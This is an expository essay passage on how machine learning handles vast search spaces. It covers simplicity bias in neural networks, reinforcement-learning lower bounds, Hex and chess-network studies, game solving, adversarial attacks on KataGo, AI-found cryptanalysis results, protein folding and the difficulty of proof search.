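One explanation is that a network's possible weight settings are spread very unevenly over the functions it can compute. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) tested this by setting the weights of a small network with 7-bit inputs at random many times and recording which function each setting computed. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38, so if all functions were equally likely, the sample would almost never contain the same one twice. Some came up far more often than others, and all the frequent ones were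 simple. Simplicity was measured by how much a compression method could shorten the string of 128 outputs; a string of zeros, for example, shrinks to almost nothing, while a string of coin tosses hardly shrinks at all.

Good generalisation might still come from some property of the network other than this bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the bias. In networks with one common kind of artificial neuron, starting from larger random weights weakens the bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data. A learner that picked among these functions at random did no better than chance. When the true function was simple, the strongly biased network did much better than chance and clearly better than the weakly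 biased one. When the true function was very complex, both networks did badly.

The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, and in the strongly biased networks the probability of each such function falls as about 2^−K. These rates cancel, so every level of complexity gets roughly the same total probability.

An idealised calculation shows why this matters. Suppose complexity runs from 1 to 128 and each level gets 1/128 of the probability. A true function of complexity 20 is one of 2^20 at its level, so random weights produce it with probability 2^−27. The functions unrelated to it have a total probability of at most 1, and each has a 2^−64 chance of matching the 64 training answers. Among networks that fit the data, the true function is therefore 2^37 times as likely as all the unrelated ones combined, a factor of more than 100 billion. Its serious competitors differ from it on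 only a few inputs, so they make few mistakes. If a function's probability fell only half as fast with complexity K, as 2^(−K/2), complex functions would take nearly all of the total, and the unrelated functions that fit the data would together be more than a thousand times as likely as the true one.

Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs and handwritten digits, where larger starting weights made test results worse. They also point out that a learner that favours simple functions does exactly as badly as one that picks at random when results are averaged over all possible true functions.

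In practice people train networks by gradient descent, adjusting the weights little by little rather than drawing them at random, and this method could add a bias of its own. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. With up to 32 training examples, randomly drawn networks that happened to fit the data did worse on new examples than networks trained by gradient descent, but with many more examples the randomly drawn networks often did as well or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Drawing weights at random until a network fit 600 images would take far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings fit all the training images and reach each level of test accuracy. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the number of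 images grew. That suggests the architecture matters more as data accumulates, though the networks had at most about 152,000 weights, each limited to +1 or −1.

The choice of complexity measure doesn't seem to matter much. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) measures a network's complexity by the degree of a polynomial that approximates it. This degree tracked test performance throughout training, across several architectures and datasets.

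Philosophers have objected that this falls short of an explanation. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical theory defines simplicity for a whole class of functions and proves that it leads to good generalisation, as in the formula above, whereas the newer accounts define it for single functions and offer no such proof. A proof does exist for drawing random weights until a network fits the data, though nobody trains large networks this way. If random weights produce the true function with probability p, this takes at most about 1/p draws. Pakman and colleagues explain that the learner is then in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions, so the formula applies with N = 1/p.

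*Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that any real learner must use some particular computable measure of description length, so its preference for simplicity is not objective in the way the theory's ideal measure might be. This preference also suits some tasks better than others. Researchers have argued that networks built from the most common type of neuron are close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables. These objections concern why networks generalise and don't cast doubt on the measurements showing that they do.

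### When knowing the structure is not enough

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that a task can be hard to learn even when its structure is known. The program in the proof has to choose H actions in a row and can try any action in a simulator. For every situation and action it has d numbers, called features. It knows that the value of each action under best play is a weighted sum of its features, and it lacks only the d weights.

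The number of trials the program needs grows only polynomially with d if it chooses one action, but if it chooses many in a row, the worst-case number grows exponentially with either d or H, whichever gives the smaller number.

The proof constructs a task with one good action hidden among a vast number of others. The features of different actions are nearly unrelated, so trying one gives almost no information about the rest. The only other clue is a reward at the last step, which gets rarer with every step added to the task. With about 25,000 features and 20 steps, the construction allows about 4 × 10^13 actions, and the final reward turns up at most once in 3.5 × 10^13 trials. The program therefore needs trillions of trials to find 25,000 numbers, whether it relies on the reward or on finding the good action by luck.

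This kind of result could still apply to Go, even though Go has only about 250 moves per position. Weisz and Szepesvári (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved that the work required can be exponential even when the number of actions grows only as the fourth root of d or the square root of H, whichever is smaller. If the number of actions stays fixed, the work is polynomial. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) reviews several attempts to avoid exponential work by adding assumptions, such as a clear gap between the best action and the second best, and concludes that in some settings the work remains exponential.

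Chance matters in these tasks. In the construction by Weisz and colleagues, every action has a fixed effect and only the final reward is random. They contrast this with an earlier theorem by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy, which shows that for tasks with no randomness, there is a program that makes at most d wrong choices however many times it plays. Go's rules have no randomness, and the same final board always gives the same winner. But nobody has shown that the value of a Go position is a weighted sum of known features, so the theorem does not explain why programs could learn the game.

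The worst case can also be much harder than the usual one. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) collected 155 small tasks without randomness from video games and grid puzzles, and listed every state in each. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions leads to a reward, so a learner choosing among A actions at each of T steps may have to try nearly all A^T sequences. With 18 actions and 100 steps, that is about 3 × 10^125.

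In 104 of the 155 tasks, however, a much simpler method was perfect. It estimates how well each action would turn out if every later action were random, then takes the best one. Bernd Brügmann's 1993 Go program chose moves in much the same way, by playing random games. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found the best strategy in 80 of those 104 tasks but in only 15 of the other 51.

For the harder tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues defined the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps a program must search exhaustively before random continuations become a good enough guide. Their bound on the amount of training needed grows exponentially with this horizon instead of with T, and it predicted PPO's results better than earlier bounds did. They tested it only on tasks with at most about 100 million states, so the figures do not carry over directly to Go.

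### Moving the work from play to training

Search and training can partly replace each other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one makes up for a given reduction in the other. The experiments used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and compared them with a program that plays perfectly at those sizes.

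On the 9 × 9 board, a program given ten times as much computing in training could play equally well with about 15 times less during the game, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training would allow a search about 225 times smaller. Jones had thought of computing during a game as much cheaper than computing in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that a search only has to deal with the current position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

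The Hex results also show that the computing needed to learn perfect play grows far more slowly than the number of positions. Each cell is empty, black or white, so a 9 × 9 board has 3^72, or about 2 × 10^34, times as many arrangements as a 3 × 3 board. The computing needed rose only about sevenfold each time the board grew one cell wider, or about 120,000-fold in all.

That growth is still exponential. A 9 × 9 board took one graphics card a little under three hours. If the trend measured on seven small boards held all the way to 19 × 19, that board would need nearly 300 million times as much computing, or almost 100,000 years on the same card. But perfect play is a much higher standard than beating people. Jones also found that performance improved smoothly with computing and that results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports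 that later research found similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

If training can take the place of search, a network might learn to do some look-ahead itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the policy network of the public chess program Leela Chess Zero. They ran the network once per position, without search. Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check what information it stored at each square.

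They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the numbers for one square into its calculation for the original. The most revealing square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its numbers in one middle layer typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the numbers for any other square had far less effect, apart from the two squares involved in the first move and the square of the altered piece. A simple classifier could also predict the player's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

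These puzzles favour positions where looking ahead helps, so the network may often not look ahead in other positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network processes moves up to seven plies ahead, though the evidence for the seventh was weak, and that it considers more than one line. The look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position. But a network that does even some look-ahead has learned a procedure it can apply to new positions, unlike a table of stored moves.

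A network that has the procedure may not use its result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer had the solution but the last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same rules. Of the replaced solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's internal numbers to weaken its preference for safe play, it found 71.7% of the replaced solutions again.

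*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where White can checkmate in one move. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it put too much weight on defending one pawn. Safe moves are usually good, so a preference for them helps the network in most games but makes it lose some unusual ones.

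### Four conditions for learning to get around size

The results suggest four conditions under which learning from a tiny share of cases works, though nobody has shown that they are sufficient. Go meets all four, and none of them involves the number of positions.

The first condition is regularity in the task. In Go, the same rules of capture apply at every point, and rotating the board changes nothing. A game with the same board and moves, but with a random table deciding who has won each finished position, would have as many positions as Go. But no program could learn from a sample of them, for the same reason that Zhang's networks could not predict random labels for new photographs.

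Learning also needs a success signal that is exact and quick to compute. The rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game, and a computer can work out the score almost instantly, so every game AlphaGo Zero played against itself gave it a correct label. A program facing the secret-action task would get almost no labels. Wrong labels also harm learning, as the partly randomised photographs showed.

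The third condition is ample training data that resembles the cases the program will face. The formula for the error rate assumes that later cases come from the same source as the examples. Self-play can supply as many games as the computers have time for, and as the program improves, its games become more like those of strong players. Even AlphaGo needed self-play, because its first value network memorised human games until DeepMind generated 30 million new ones. Leela's missed sacrifices show that a network can still go wrong in positions that its training games rarely reach.

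Finally, training on few positions is enough only if the program doesn't have to be right in every case. An error rate of 3.6% on the 1,024 inputs of the toy example allows up to 36 wrong answers, and the formula doesn't show which they are. A Go program can tolerate such errors because it only has to beat its opponent most of the time. The errors matter much more if the opponent can find positions where the program makes them and steer the game toward those positions, as some of KataGo's opponents have.

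## Where size still puts a task out of reach

Training on few positions can make a program strong, but it cannot solve a game. Solving requires a proof, which a single wrong result can ruin, so occasional errors are a problem in a way they aren't for strong play. The number of positions therefore matters again, although a proof doesn't have to visit all of them.

### How a proof skips positions

As in alpha-beta pruning, a proof that Black can at least draw needs only one good move at each Black turn, but it must include a reply to every White move. A proof that White can also at least draw then shows that the game is a draw with perfect play.

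In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the proof took about 10^14 evaluations, or one for every five million positions. According to *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023), the team worked backward from finished games to calculate the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. Searches from the opening then only had to reach one of those positions instead of the end of the game.

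Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that Othello is also a draw. The proof had four steps:

1. List all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, treating mirror images and rotations as the same position. Estimate the result of each with Edax, a strong Othello program.
2. Pick 2,587 of them that would together prove a draw if the estimates were right.
3. Search from those to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and have Edax play each one out to an exact result.
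4. Where an exact result contradicts an estimate, add more positions and repeat until none are left to solve.

The estimates only decided what to prove first, so a wrong one made the work longer but did not make the proof wrong. The whole search covered about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, at most one in 6.5 billion of Othello's 10^28. At the speed Takizawa measured, a single 3 GHz processor core would need about 1,300 years to complete the search.

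How much a proof can skip varies enormously between games. In *Solving games*, written before the checkers proof, Heule and Rothkrantz argued that the size of the solution, meaning the number of positions for which the proof has to store a move, determines which games people can solve. The table uses their figures for qubic (four in a row in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube), go-moku, and awari (an African game of sowing seeds). For checkers and Othello, it gives the number of positions searched, which is a different measure.

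| Game | Year solved | Positions | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 1980 | 10^30 | 2,929 stored |
| Go-moku | 1994 | 10^105 | 138,790 stored |
| Awari | 2002 | 9 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^11 stored |
| Checkers | 2007 | 5 × 10^20 | 10^14 searched |
| Othello | 2023 | 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 searched |

Awari has by far the fewest positions in the table, but its solvers found no shortcut and computed every one. In go-moku, a player with four in a row and one open end threatens to win on the next move, so the opponent must block there. A series of such threats leaves very few replies to cover. Qubic has 192 symmetries, which reduce the 249,984 ways to play the first three moves to seven.

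### Why chess and Go remain unsolved

Nobody has found a shortcut like go-moku's for chess or full-size Go, so checkers and Othello are better guides to the work involved. Solving each of those games took a search of roughly N^(2/3) positions, where N is the number of possible positions. By the same formula, chess would take a search of about 10^30 positions, which is several hundred billion times the Othello search and would take almost a million years on a billion processor cores. Go on a 19 × 19 board would take more than 10^110 positions, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Two games are weak evidence for a general formula, but the Go search would still be impossible if the estimate were 10^80 times too high.

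Most of the extra work comes from bad moves. A program that only has to play well can ignore poor moves for both sides, which keeps its search tree narrow. A solver has to refute every move by the losing side, including the bad ones. Takizawa found that much of the Othello computation went into positions where one side was already clearly ahead, which the proof could not leave out. Some were surprisingly slow to solve, probably because Edax's evaluation function is inaccurate in positions that rarely occur in real games.

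This also limits how much neural networks can help solvers. According to Müller, a network takes much longer to evaluate a position than a simple formula does, and a solver must get through huge numbers of very unlikely positions. Networks can still help choose the order of work. One group trained a network to predict the size of each position's proof, so that the solver could start with the smallest, and used it to solve some openings of a simplified form of Go.

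By 2009 researchers had solved Go on boards up to 5 × 6, and in November 2023 Müller listed 6 × 6 as a near-term challenge. A 6 × 6 board has at most 3^36 arrangements, about 1.5 × 10^17, and checkers has over 3,000 times as many positions. Go on the 6 × 6 board is still harder to solve, partly because captures empty points that can be played on again, so a line of play can have more moves than the board has points. In checkers pieces only leave the board, and in Othello each move fills another square.

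Working backward from finished games, researchers have built databases that give the exact result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and work on eight was under way in 2023. Newer solutions mostly concern small boards. *The 3×3 Solution to the Game of Tak* (Marrow, 2025) filled in the last cases of a proof that the first player wins Tak on its smallest board. As of December 2026, chess and 19 × 19 Go remain unsolved.

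### An opponent that looks for mistakes

A program's exploitability is how much an opponent who knew its whole strategy could gain. It can be calculated for some games. Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker, has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. In 2015 researchers produced a strategy for it so close to perfect that a lifetime of play could not reveal the difference. The computation took 900 core-years, according to Müller.

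Go has far too many positions for that calculation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the public Go program that now gives the best human players a handicap (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

Training followed AlphaZero's method, except that the adversary played against a fixed KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. When the adversary's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game to the full program, so it trained first against older, weaker versions and faced later versions or deeper search each time its win rate passed a threshold.

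The first adversary won by leaving stones inside KataGo's territory near the end of the game. KataGo passed as if it had already won, but under the scoring rules it had trained on, the territory around those stones didn't count, so the adversary passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack.

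The second adversary exploits a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late. This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched program, it won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be stronger than any human, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

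KataGo beats professionals but can lose to this adversary, which otherwise plays so badly that most amateurs can beat it. The same adversary beat other top Go programs that it had never trained against. People can also learn the method and use it without a computer. Wang and colleagues report that human experts, including co-author Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, consistently beat several superhuman programs this way.

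KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested the result in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They trained an existing adversary further against the December 2023 version, and it won 65% of games. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack too. Another round of adversary training produced one that aimed for a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The original adversary had won nearly every game, so KataGo's extra training did make the attack harder. Tseng and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different kind of neural network, but newly trained adversaries beat both.

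Two conditions fail here. Rings of this kind were presumably rare in KataGo's games against itself, so its training data did not resemble the positions it faced. And because the opponent can steer the game into a rare position that KataGo misjudges, that one error can lose it almost every game.

Go has too many positions for anyone to check them all and certify that KataGo has no such weakness. Size does not explain this particular weakness, though, because people can easily handle the inner shapes that differ between the attacks correctly. A better learner might judge rings correctly, but proving that it had no other weakness would still be infeasible.

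### Searching for a secret key

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone without the key should be unable to read it. AES, the standard cipher since 2001, has a 128-bit version with 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. Chess has over a million times as many positions, yet programs learned to play it from a small sample of them. Nobody can find an AES key by learning from a small sample of keys, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

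A chess program can distinguish better moves from worse ones, but testing a wrong key doesn't show how close it is to the right one. If a lock had 128 switches and a display showing how many were set correctly, a thief could open it by testing each of the 128 switches at most once and undoing any flip that lowered the count. Without the display, each failed attempt rules out only one setting, and the thief needs 2^127 attempts on average. A good cipher is like the lock without the display, because decrypting with a key that has 127 of its 128 bits right produces output as meaningless as decrypting with a random key.

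*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) explains that designers of symmetric cryptography deliberately try to remove every symmetry or pattern that would let an attacker describe the computation more simply. For example, BLAKE3, a function that computes a fixed-length fingerprint of any data, is a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XOR operations, which compare bits and output 1 where they differ. Combining addition with XOR disrupts the simple algebra that each has on its own.

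Breaking encryption fails only one of the four conditions, regularity. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can test any key exactly and almost instantly. The attacker can also generate as much training data as they want by encrypting messages under random keys. They don't need to succeed every time, since recovering one key in a hundred would be a disaster for the users. But no pattern links the output to the key, so a learner can't generalize to new keys, just as a network trained on randomly labeled photographs can't generalize to new photographs.

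Nobody has proved that AES lacks a hidden pattern, and confidence in it rests on its design and on 25 years of failed attacks. Public-key systems, which let strangers communicate without first sharing a secret, are more vulnerable. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, points out that they need a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, except for whoever holds the secret. Only a few mathematical objects are known to work, and they all have a lot of structure.

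### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could use a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but did not know whether an attacker could find one. The model found one in about 60 hours of work. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of nearly 70 million.

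The attack uses the symmetry to shrink the search, then tries the remaining possibilities by brute force. The number of operations still grows exponentially with key size, so HAWK, which no deployed system used, could recover its security by doubling its keys. But that would make it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. HAWK-512 was designed to take 2^128 operations to break, but Aumasson now estimates at most 2^108, and speculatively as few as 2^81.

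The most discussed result was an algorithm for quantum computers, found by unreleased Claude models, that attacks structured lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption faster, and two US standards already in wide use, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on them. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic published the result on 30 November, two weeks after sharing drafts with cryptographers and the US government.

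The algorithm exploits that regularity, but its advantage appears only for enormous lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, says that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Trying every 128-bit key takes only 2^128 attempts. The advantage grows with the size of each structured component, called its degree, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and gain security by adding components. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) therefore advises users of the standards to change nothing for now. CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether that will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without the extra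 structure.

In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that testing whether a set of logical constraints has a solution takes exponential time in the worst case, but the result has a similar gap between theory and practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

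Ciphers like AES scramble data in repeated rounds, and researchers test them by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic reported three such attacks by Mythos in July.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in the full cipher | Earlier best | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | Published in 2013 | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA | 13 | 24 | 2^98 message pairs, 2^86 work | Under 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop |
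| Serpent-128 | 6 | 32 | Over 2^70 message pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical to run |

The AES attack also combines structure with brute force. The earlier method compared guesses with a huge stored table and had to try all 256 values of one byte. Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip that guess. The rest of the attack still needs about 2^89 cipher operations, and the attacker must get 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted under the secret key.

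The gain on LEA was far larger, which shows that the earlier figure of 2^86 was the work required by the best method people had found, not the difficulty of the problem. All three ciphers remain unbroken at their full number of rounds. Aumasson thought the AES attack was perhaps less significant than the fact that Mythos had found nothing stronger, let alone an attack on the full cipher.

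## Protein folding and mathematical proof

Cipher designers remove patterns, but nobody has done this to proteins or mathematics. People have still argued that a protein has too many possible shapes, and a theorem too many possible proofs, for a computer to find the right one. AI has since had enough success at both tasks to test those arguments.

### Levinthal's count of protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated how many shapes a chain of 150 amino acids could take. Such a chain has about 300 bonds that can rotate, and ten settings for each gives 10^300 shapes. Trying them all at 10^13 shapes per second would take about 10^279 years.

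Levinthal used this number to argue that proteins cannot fold by trying shapes at random, because real proteins fold in seconds. He proposed that neighbouring amino acids quickly form small stable pieces, which then guide the rest of the chain. He added that the final shape need not have the lowest possible energy, because the chain might never reach the shape that does. People often cite the number for a different purpose, to show how hard it is to predict a protein's shape.

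In *Levinthal's paradox* (1992), Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi analysed a simple model in which wrong local arrangements have slightly higher energy than right ones. This small bias cut the search from an astronomical time to a biologically realistic one. The bias works like the display on the lock with 128 switches, because it lets the chain fix one piece at a time.

### Proofs that folding is NP-hard

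Complexity theorists have studied simplified versions of folding. In the HP model, each amino acid is either H (water-avoiding) or P (water-loving), and the chain lies on a grid without crossing itself. The best fold has the most pairs of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The chain HPPH has five possible shapes on a flat grid, ignoring rotations and reflections. Only the U shape brings the two H's together, so it is the best fold.

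Berger and Leighton (1998) proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid in the same year. Aviezri Fraenkel, who had helped prove that generalised chess is hard, published a similar result for other folding models in 1993.

These theorems concern the best fold of any sequence, including sequences built to be difficult. There are 20^150, or about 10^195, possible chains of 150 amino acids, and living things use a minute fraction of them. Evolution also tends to remove proteins that fold unreliably. The hard cases may therefore be rare among the proteins biologists study. An organism also needs only a shape that works, not necessarily the best one.

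### How AlphaFold 2 used evolution

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, uses a neural network trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, rather than searching through shapes for the one with the lowest energy. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

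The network keeps a set of numbers for each pair of positions and updates them repeatedly. One kind of update uses three positions at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A final stage converts these numbers into atomic coordinates. The program then refines its prediction by feeding it back in.

In CASP, a competition held every two years, teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded scores around 90 as comparable with experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives its median error for the protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

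AlphaFold exploits regularities that already existed in natural proteins, and decades of laboratory work had supplied the examples. The program does worse when data is scarce. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

Predicting a final shape is only part of the folding problem. As of 2026, how a chain reaches its shape is still an open question, and so is how to predict every shape of a protein that has several. Chakravarty and Porter (2022) tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 proteins known to switch between two folds, and 94% of its predictions matched one fold but not the other. Many proteins also have long stretches with no fixed shape. Nobody has a fast way to find the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary sequence, which is the task the NP-hardness proofs concern.

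### Lighthill, Rabin and the explosion of proofs

The 1957 speech that predicted a computer chess champion within ten years also predicted that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem in that time. Early programs proved simple theorems in logic and then made little progress. In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the applied mathematician James Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion. A theorem prover makes new statements by combining ones it already has, and Lighthill wrote that the growth in the number of possible combinations was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

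A year later the computer scientist Michael Rabin made the case with a theorem. Presburger arithmetic covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is either y + y or y + y + 1 for some y". An algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that every such algorithm needs more than

2^(2^(cn))

steps for at least one statement of each sufficiently large length n, where c is a fixed positive constant. Lengthening the statement by 1/c symbols squares the bound, so a million steps becomes a trillion and then 10^24.

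The theorem guarantees at least one hard statement at each large length, but it does not establish how common such statements are or whether mathematicians would ever ask about them. It therefore does not support Rabin's inference that even short statements would "very often, perhaps even almost always" have impractically long proofs.

### Dean and Naibo's updated argument

Two philosophers, Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo, revived this argument for the age of machine learning. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, set it out in three premises:

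1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and complexity theory accurately measures how difficult it is.
2. The problem of deciding which statements are provable has high computational complexity.
3. If a problem has high complexity, deciding arbitrary instances of it is inherently difficult on any computer people can build and use.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

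The first premise treats proof discovery as a decision problem with infinitely many instances. The problem is to decide, for any statement, whether it can be proved from a fixed set of axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics. Dean and Naibo accept that mathematicians rarely write fully formal proofs, but argue that finding the informal proof is usually the harder part.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied the main support for the second premise in 1936, when they proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a statement has a proof. A program that checks every possible proof in order of length will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise it will run forever. Weaker systems are still hard. Rabin's bound applies to Presburger arithmetic, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula of propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or" and "not".

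For the third premise, Dean and Naibo argue that neural networks are also subject to these limits. Graphics processors do many calculations at once, but the number is fixed, so they cannot change how the work grows with the size of the problem.

The weak point is the step from the third premise to the conclusion. The premise concerns arbitrary statements, but mathematicians want answers to particular ones. The same gap separates the theorem about n × n chess from play on an ordinary board. Dean and Naibo recognized the gap and gave the example of prime numbers. Testing whether an arbitrary large number is prime is relatively hard, but there is a much quicker test for numbers one less than a power of two. The questions mathematicians care about might similarly be easier than average, or they might be harder.

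### Their evidence from earlier computer proofs

Dean and Naibo therefore examined three results that computers had achieved and argued that all three came from brute force, meaning that a program generated candidates and tested them.

In 1996 William McCune's program EQP solved the Robbins problem, the question of whether three short equations are enough to define the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The successful run took eight days and tried about 2.6 million rewritings to find a 13-line proof.

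In 2016 Heule and colleagues studied whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. They showed that this is possible up to n = 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. There are 2^7825, or about 10^2355, ways to colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their program ruled out all of them in a few processor-years and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

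The most recent result came from FunSearch, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and a fixed procedure scores them. It found a set of 512 eight-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that contains no evenly spaced triple. The previous record was 496. There are about 10^1975 possible sets, and FunSearch needed roughly 2.5 million attempts.

Calling all this brute force stretches the term. FunSearch tested about 1 in 10^1969 of the possible sets, a smaller fraction than Deep Blue examined of possible chess games. If "brute force" covers any generate-and-test method, however few candidates it tests, then calling a method brute force doesn't show that it will fail on large problems. Dean and Naibo noticed how small the fraction was and asked whether such successes had an explanation or were just luck.

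Dean and Naibo also argued that all three questions had a simple logical form. Each comes down to whether something exists that a computer can check, such as a proof from the Robbins equations, a value of n or a large set. If it exists, trying candidates one after another will eventually find it. Logicians call a statement that such a thing exists a Σ1 statement. Most famous open problems have a more complicated form, and they thought that a computer's success on one of them "may still be a long way off".

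### Why a search could not confirm the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which controls how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent version that needs only arithmetic. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when

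σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln H

for every whole number n from 1 up. For n = 12 the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A single n that broke the inequality would disprove the hypothesis. A trillion values that satisfied it would leave infinitely many unchecked. Statements of this form, called Π1, can be refuted but not confirmed by a search through cases, so the hypothesis fell outside what Dean and Naibo expected brute force to settle.

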